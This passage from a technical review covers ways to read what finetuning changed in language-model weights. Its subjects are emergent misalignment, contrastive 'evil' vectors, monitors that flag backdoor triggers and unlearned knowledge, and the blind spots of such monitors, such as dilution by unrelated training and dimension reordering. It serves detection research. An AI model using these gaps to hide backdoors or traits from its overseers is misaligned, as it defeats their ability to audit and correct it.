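Timber shrinks the weaker directions of a diff, using the diff's effective rank as the cut-off. Because that rank is high, the edit to Qwen3-0.6B left 98.9% of the diff's energy unchanged, and Altaf detected no effect on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues reported a gain of 5.1 points for this model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Altaf measured a gain of 0.9 points (interval −2.1 to +4.0), though his test set-up differed from theirs.

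Shrinking the whole diff evenly, to about 75% of its size on average, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.3% to 65.8%. The share of problems that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 85.1% to 87.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, shrinking the diff evenly by somewhat more lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, with an interval that just includes zero. These edits change only the size of the diff in each matrix, so they isolate the effect of size better than comparisons between training runs do. Size clearly affected behaviour, but a smaller change was better on one test and possibly worse on the other.

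### Broad effects from a confined change

Training only a small part of a model can also change its behaviour widely. Emergent misalignment, described earlier, appears even when only one of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct is trained. Researchers added LoRA matrices of rank 4 or 32 to layer 21, 31, 41 or 51 alone, trained them on insecure code, then asked the models questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

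Training layer 21 or layer 41 produced many misaligned answers, including advice to commit crimes. Training layer 31 had a moderate effect and training layer 51 had almost none. At a given rank, all four models had the same training data and number of trainable weights, so neither can explain the difference between layer 21 and layer 51.

A change confined to one layer can still be large, because training can push that layer much further than it would move if every layer could change. A fair test of size would therefore compare the norms of the four diffs with each other and with the norm of the diff from an ordinary LoRA run. All the single-layer models were also less coherent than the original, especially the one with layer 21 trained. GPT-4o sometimes gave incoherent answers low alignment scores, so the amount of misalignment is uncertain.

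Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, varied only which weights they trained. They froze LoRA's A matrices and trained a fixed number of entries in the B matrices. Before training, they chose the entries either at random or by taking those with the largest average gradient over a few examples. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 10,000 trained entries under GRPO and 50,000 under SFT.

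| Training and test | Before training | Random entries | High-gradient entries | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| SFT, average of seven tests | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |

Under GRPO, training 10,000 random entries achieved almost nothing, while training 10,000 selected entries did as well as ordinary LoRA. Under SFT, it hardly mattered which entries were trained. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this difference to how consistent the gradients were. The average cosine between gradients at different steps was 0.76 for SFT and 0.04 for GRPO, so under GRPO the updates to most entries largely cancelled out.

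The chosen entries also moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones under GRPO, so the two runs differ in how far the entries moved as well as which entries moved. A factor of two in distance seems too small to explain a gain of 55 points rather than 0.3, but scaling up the random entries' movement to match would test this. The gap between chosen and random entries was also much smaller in models that already followed instructions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 43.6% to 50.2% with random entries and to 50.8% with chosen ones.

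### Where drift and forgetting rise together

Other comparisons do link larger weight changes to larger changes in behaviour. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SFT with a method designed to reduce forgetting. The method rewrites the training answers in a style closer to the model's own, and trains the model to stay close to the original model's predictions on text it generates itself. The paper measured SmolLM3-3B's relative distance from its original weights. The accuracy figures are averages over five training domains.

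| SmolLM3-3B | Mean relative distance | Open-ended questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 68.0% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.0524 | 61.5% | 24.9% |
| RAFT | 0.0458 | 66.8% | 31.4% |

RAFT changed the weights less than SFT and caused less forgetting, but the difference in forgetting was much larger. The RAFT diff is 12.6% smaller. If it pointed in the same direction as the SFT diff, the quadratic formula would predict a KL divergence about 24% lower. On open-ended questions, RAFT lost 1.2 points and SFT lost 6.5, so the loss was 82% lower. Forgetting need not be proportional to KL, but the gap suggests that RAFT also changed the direction of the update in a way that reduced forgetting. This is a single comparison between two methods, and the researchers say that weight distance isn't the only factor in forgetting.

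Learning-rate sweeps provide more data points within one method. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news passages at five learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00001. Ordinary finetuning reduced instruction following more as the rate rose, by 14.9 points at the highest rate. A higher learning rate normally moves the weights further, so drift and forgetting very likely rose together. Xie and Alanwar's LoRA finetune at two learning rates, described earlier, fits this pattern.

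The same sweep shows that the link is weaker when comparing different methods. Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to make the same predictions for a sentence without its context as it would with it, caused a loss of only 8.4 points at the highest learning rate. It also taught the model more of the new facts.

### Conditions for using size as a guide

The size of a weight change is most informative when its direction stays fixed, as when a researcher scales one diff up or down. The researcher can then test the quadratic formula by measuring KL divergence from the base model twice on the same text, once with half the diff added and once with all of it. If the second value is about four times the first, the approximation probably holds along that direction, and drift can be used to estimate KL on that text. If not, the change is too large for the formula, and the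 researcher has to measure KL directly.

Drift can also be a reasonable guide to changes in behaviour when comparing runs that share a base model, data, loss and optimizer and differ only in learning rate or number of steps. The runs should cover a wide range of drift, because small differences can come from the random seed. The measure of behaviour should stay the same across runs, since a change that improves one skill can damage another.

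Equal drift is weak evidence of equal effects on behaviour when the data or the method differs, as Altaf's half-swapped DPO run showed. A very small drift doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour either, given the earlier super-weight example.

In these cases a researcher can run both models on the same text and compute the KL divergence directly. This needs no gradients or further training, but it can miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger.

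## Reading what was learned from the weight difference

The measures described so far give the size, shape and location of a weight diff, but not what the model learned. For example, Altaf's real and half-swapped DPO runs looked almost identical on these measures. Researchers have developed several methods for reading the content of a diff. The simplest scores how closely a diff resembles one whose content is known. A more informative method finds the inputs on which the learned behaviour is active, and the most detailed makes the finetuned model generate a description of its own change.

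### Comparing an unknown diff with a known one

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the term "task vector" in 2022 for the weight diff from finetuning on a particular task. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, Ilharco and colleagues added such vectors to image models to give them a skill and subtracted them to remove one. Cao and colleagues later added the diff from instruction training to another model with the same architecture, which transferred much of the instruct model's behaviour.

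A task vector contains everything that training changed, not just the skill it is named after. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) subtracted task vectors from three medical models in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*. The table gives average accuracy on ten medical tests.

| Medical model | Starting model | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloe-Alpha | Llama 3 8B, pretrained only | 72.4% | 25.3% |
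| Aloe-Beta | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5, already an instruct model | 79.3% | 78.9% |

After the subtraction, Aloe-Alpha scored 10.3% on a four-choice test of clinical knowledge. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected form. Its "medical" vector therefore seems to include a good deal of general instruction following. An unknown diff could have a high cosine with this vector and be unrelated to medicine.

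Contrastive weight vectors, which researchers proposed in 2025, remove much of this shared content. The researcher has a model answer simple questions twice, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that asks for a trait such as being evil, and once with a prompt that asks for the opposite. The researcher then deletes the system prompts and finetunes one copy of the model on each set of answers. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the contrastive vector is

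w = θ₊ − θ₋

The base weights cancel out, and so does anything both copies learned equally, such as the format of the answers. To test an unknown weight difference from the same base model, the researcher computes its cosine similarity with w.

For example, suppose that one weight controls the answer format and another controls the trait. Training towards the trait changes them by (2, 1), and training against it changes them by (2, −1). Subtracting the second change from the first gives w = (0, 2).

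| Unknown diff | Cosine with the plain task vector (2, 1) | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|
| Format only, (2, 0) | 0.89 | 0 |
| Format and some of the trait, (2, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.24 |

The plain task vector gives both diffs a high score, while w separates them. In real models the cancellation is incomplete because the two copies also differ by random training noise. Khan and colleagues estimated that this noise made up nearly all of the squared length of their specialised diffs. A real match may therefore have a low cosine, and researchers need control diffs to decide which values are unusual.

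The researchers who proposed the method tested it on emergent misalignment. They finetuned models on datasets known to cause it and on control datasets, then compared the resulting diffs with "evil" vectors. Apart from a few odd cases, the cosine similarity between a diff and an evil vector predicted whether the diff came from a harmful dataset, without any examples of misaligned answers. They built some of the evil vectors from emergent-misalignment datasets and others from answers to personality questions. The vectors from personality questions are the harder test, because vectors from the harmful datasets could match new diffs just because the datasets have features in common.

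Other experiments support the claim that these vectors contain the trait. Adding a sycophancy vector to a model's weights changed how much it flattered and agreed with users. This effect often generalized to new kinds of questions better than that of activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations instead.

The researchers are cautious about using the method for monitoring. They note that a single, possibly unreliable number gives a developer little to act on. They tested only simple, controlled tasks, and monitoring worked better with LoRA than with full finetuning. The vector may also capture only misalignment that people can already recognise, because people specified the trait used to create it. It would miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning about a problem rather than from a change in its general character.

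A low cosine is also evidence against only the trait that the vector represents. A model could have a low cosine with the "evil" vector and still have learned to conceal mistakes, so a developer has to decide in advance which traits to look for.

### Watching the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan take directions from the unknown diff itself, so they don't have to choose a trait. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from the diff of each attention output matrix and each down-projection matrix, and monitor how closely the model's activations align with them.

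They expect these directions to be meaningful because of the form of a gradient, described earlier. If training repeats a single input, every plain gradient step has rank 1 and the same input direction, so the sum of the steps also has rank 1. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Its training examples all contain the trigger, so their updates may add up along a few strong directions. This is only an intuition, because a real run uses many different inputs, and training changes the activations that reach each layer.

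The monitoring procedure has four steps:

1. Run the finetuned model on ordinary chats and compute the cosine between every token's activation and every monitored direction.
2. Record the lowest and highest cosine seen for each direction.
3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01.
4. Extend the range to include the new value.

For example, if ordinary chats had cosines between −0.10 and 0.15 with a given direction, a token with a cosine of 0.40 would trigger an alarm.

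Zhong and Raghunathan also derive an upper limit on the false alarm rate. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. The procedure skips the last three of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers and monitors 1,160 directions in the rest. With one range per direction, the limit after 50,000 chats is 4.6%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because unusual inputs often fall outside several ranges at once and the procedure ignores very small deviations.

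### Backdoor tests

The main tests used versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The monitor checks each input after the prompt and again after the model's answer. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows how often the monitor flagged ordinary chats.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged after prompt | Flagged after answer | False alarms |
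|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full finetuning | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full finetuning | Either of two made-up words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| RL on poisoned preferences | One phrase or string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93% to 100%, but this range leaves out the LoRA model with three triggers. They suggest that this model did worse because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats, which would have widened the normal ranges. When they trained a replacement with three made-up words as triggers, the monitor flagged 52.5% of prompts but still only 69.7% of completed answers. Common trigger words therefore explain only part of the problem, and having several separate triggers may also spread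 the change over more directions.

In the fully finetuned models with a one-word trigger, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt at step 100, but the backdoor only began to work around step 250. The strongest directions can therefore reveal a trigger before it changes the model's answers.

The models trained with RL provide the most convincing result, because Zhong and Raghunathan measured these models' diffs from the pretrained Llama 2, so the diffs included changes from ordinary safety training as well as the backdoor. For comparison, they also flagged inputs whose activations differed in size by an unusually large amount between the base and finetuned models. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, this simpler test caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger, because safety training had changed the model's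 response to those too. The monitored directions work better because they can separate two changes of similar size.

Results also depend on how the test models were trained. In an earlier round of experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan used training data that left the fully finetuned models incoherent. When the backdoor required two trigger words together, the monitor flagged 56% of completed answers in that round and 100% after they improved the data.

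### Finding and reversing unlearning

Unlearning is finetuning meant to remove knowledge from a model. The monitor flagged 91% of completed answers about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of answers about harmful topics in another model. It flagged only 36% in a third model, Zephyr-RMU, which had supposedly lost hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. False alarms on ordinary chats stayed below 2%.

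Zhong and Raghunathan also tested whether the directions cause the unlearned behaviour. When an activation a exceeded the normal range along a direction u, they removed that component, replacing a with a − (a·u)u. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%. The intervention raised it to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss, and hardly changed the model's general knowledge score. These directions were therefore suppressing knowledge that the weights still contained.

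To get this result, they narrowed the normal ranges until 8.5% of ordinary inputs raised an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, the intervention recovered only about a quarter of the loss. It also failed on the Harry Potter model, which mentioned the series again but attributed it to the wrong author.

### Auditing released models

For a general audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the transcripts with the highest and lowest cosines. GPT-5.1 then described in at most ten words what ten transcripts from each group had in common.

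Some of the labels matched the models' behaviour. Qwen had 26 labels that mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But OLMo had fewer emoji labels than Llama and used emoji far more often, so the number of labels is not a good measure of how strong a habit is.

OLMo's public training data allowed a more direct check. Requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up about 0.1% of the data and appeared in three labels. Political content made up 3.7% of the SFT data and 1.7% of the DPO data but appeared in no labels. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much. The labelling could also have hidden the topic. In one Llama direction, two of the ten transcripts were about Chinese politics,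 but the other eight were about different subjects, so the short label described only where the transcripts were cut off.

Computing the directions requires no data, but interpreting them does. If none of the million transcripts contains a backdoor's trigger, the audit can't find the backdoor. The monitor can still catch it when a user later enters the trigger.

### Training a model to describe its own change

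Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), the method that Goel and colleagues developed, gives an answer in words. They first finetune many copies of a base model on known topics, which gives a set of labelled diffs. They then train a single LoRA adapter, A, that makes each copy name its own topic. If M_i is one finetuned copy, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and y_i is the right answer, training minimises

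(1/n) Σ loss(M_i + A; q, y_i)

The weights of every M_i stay fixed, and only A changes. The adapter has to work with thousands of different diffs, so it can't memorise one answer. To read a new diff, a researcher adds A to the new finetuned model and asks the same question.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 diffs, each with its own hidden topic and trigger code, like the NBA model described earlier. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. Another language model scored each answer against the true topic, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was "Art Exhibitions". The table gives average scores for the same type of adapter on several kinds of test diff.

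| Test diffs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, as in training | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Rank 64 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Full finetuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| News stories instead of hidden topics | 1.25 | 1.08 |

Asking 20 ordinary questions with the secret code added to each one scored 4.73 and 4.62. With rank-1 diffs, the adapter did about as well without the code. It also scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training.

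Transfer to full finetuning depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B, 31% of the answers received the top score and 43% the lowest. The hidden behaviours were still present, since 20 questions with the code scored 4.53. The low average therefore mostly reflects a failure of the adapter.

Goel and colleagues also trained diffs on invented news stories, and a separate adapter to state the headline behind each diff. This adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. But the news adapter and the topic adapter could not do each other's tasks. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training set, and expect more varied diffs and questions to help.

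When they trained adapters to report the trigger code instead of the topic, none of the 100 answers was right for any of the five models. Guessing a three-digit code would be right about one time in a thousand, so this is no better than chance. They suggest this is because a model can produce a learned behaviour more easily than it can work backwards to the input that activates it, but they have not shown this.

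An adapter's wrong answers can also look as plausible as its right ones. For a diff whose hidden topic was the "Vietnamese War", the adapter answered "The Great Wall of China". Testing the adapter on diffs with no hidden topic would show how often it reports one anyway.

It is also unclear to what extent DIT reads the weight difference itself. The adapter runs inside the finetuned model, so it may instead respond to the activations that difference produces. Goel and colleagues leave this question open.

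### Reading activations and logits instead

Other methods run the base and finetuned models on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text, subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the finetuned model's, and averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five token positions.

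They then convert these average differences into related words. They also add the differences to the finetuned model's activations while it writes, which makes its output resemble the finetuning data. One Qwen model had learned to prefer cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its average difference gave words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", although the web text had nothing to do with cats.

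Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others showed emergent misalignment or played a game with a secret word. A GPT-5 agent saw the results for each model and described what that model had been trained to do, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A description that got the subject roughly right received a 2, and higher grades required specific details.

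| Information given to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The agent could usually identify the subject from the activation differences alone, but it identified the details much less often. The scores can't be compared directly with DIT's because the models, training objectives and grading rules differ.

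*Diff Mining* uses logits, which can reveal a change too small to appear in generated text. If finetuning raises the probability of "cake" from 0.001% to 0.01% in an unrelated sentence, the model will still almost never write the word there. But the word's logit rises by about 2.3 relative to the others, which may be one of the largest changes in the vocabulary. The method ranks tokens by how often each one is among those with the largest logit increases at a position in the text.

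A refinement groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, it produced one group of baking words and another of mostly coding words. A third contained almost only fragments of words in capital letters, which came from headings in the synthetic documents. The method therefore picks up the format of the training data as well as its subject.

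On models with deliberately added biases, *Diff Mining* found tokens related to about a third of the biases in a single pass, without questions aimed at any of them. Its results depend on the text it is run on, so English text may not reveal a behaviour that appears only in another language.

### Narrow finetuning makes easy test cases

Minder and colleagues argue that their results are unusually good because their models were trained on very narrow data. If every example is about cake baking, a model can lower its loss by moving its activations towards baking on every input, regardless of its content.

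They tested this explanation by restoring the base model's activations along the average difference while leaving all other directions unchanged. This raised the loss on the finetuning data in all three models, so the shift was helping them predict that data. In two of the models, it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text. Both results would be expected from overfitting. In the third model, the effect on web text was no larger than that of replacing activations along other directions.

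Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 finetuning documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. With equal amounts of both, no agent using their method averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one web sample for every ten documents reduced the traces to about the level of the base model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

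With mixed data, *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio, and the agent that used its results also received better grades. Evidence of the training may therefore remain even when one measure no longer detects it.

These results raise doubts about how well the tests of weight-based methods represent ordinary finetuning. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, each weight diff came from finetuning on 270 questions and answers about one topic. In Zhong and Raghunathan's fully finetuned backdoor models, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. Such narrow training may give the hidden behaviour a much larger share of the weight diff than it would have after a developer's full post-training.

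The signal could weaken as unrelated changes make up a larger share of the diff. Suppose the part of the diff due to a trait has length 1 and points in the same direction as a contrastive vector. If unrelated training adds a part of length 3 at right angles, the cosine between the diff and the vector falls from 1 to 0.32. If the unrelated part has length 10, the cosine is only 0.10.

A monitor that uses only the 20 strongest directions of each matrix could miss the trait completely if unrelated training produced more than 20 stronger directions. This could easily happen in released models. In Altaf's measurements, their diffs typically had more than 20 directions per matrix above the noise level.

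The mixing experiments measured activations and logits, so they do not show how quickly weight-based methods would deteriorate. The backdoors trained with RL are some evidence that a weight-based method can work when the diff also contains broader training. A direct test would train the same backdoor or hidden topic with increasing amounts of unrelated data and apply each method to every version. It would also need to check that each model still learned the behaviour, so that a missing behaviour is not mistaken for a failure of the method.

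### What each method presupposes

All of these methods require the right base model, but they use it in different ways. The table gives the other main requirements.

| Method | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive weight vector | Two opposite finetunes of the same base for each trait | One cosine per trait |
| Top singular vectors | Ordinary text to set the normal ranges | Flagged inputs or short labels |
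| DIT | Thousands of labelled diffs from the same base | A description in words |
| Activation Difference Lens | Text to run through both models | Related words and generated text |
| Diff Mining | Text, and the same vocabulary in both models | Lists of tokens |

Subtracting the wrong base can produce directions that have nothing to do with the finetuning. A researcher who didn't check the model's lineage could label the strongest directions of such a diff, like the OLMo 2 one described earlier, without noticing the mistake. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested a method that needs no base, using the singular vectors of the finetuned weights themselves. Detection ranged from 7% to 100% across the five RL-trained models, with about 10% false alarms.

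Comparing a finetuned model with its nearest ancestor is not always necessary, though. Minder and colleagues compared ten models trained on false facts with their pretrained versions instead of the chat models they were finetuned from. The agent's grades did not change significantly, because the narrow training still stood out from the chat training. Broader finetuning may not stand out in the same way.

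Reordering the dimensions of the residual stream, a special case of the rotation symmetry described earlier, could hide a change from any method that subtracts weights or activations. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an unusually large weight difference would reveal the reordering. Reordering would not affect Diff Mining, which compares only logits.

Each DIT adapter is trained for one base model, although DIT does not subtract the base weights when reading a new diff. Goel and colleagues took about 29 seconds on one H100 processor to make each rank-1 diff for Qwen3-4B, so the 4,660 training diffs took about 38 hours, not counting the time to train the adapter. That is a modest amount of computing time for a small model. Choosing the labels is harder, because to find an unfamiliar kind of change, a developer has to create training examples similar enough to it for the adapter to generalise.
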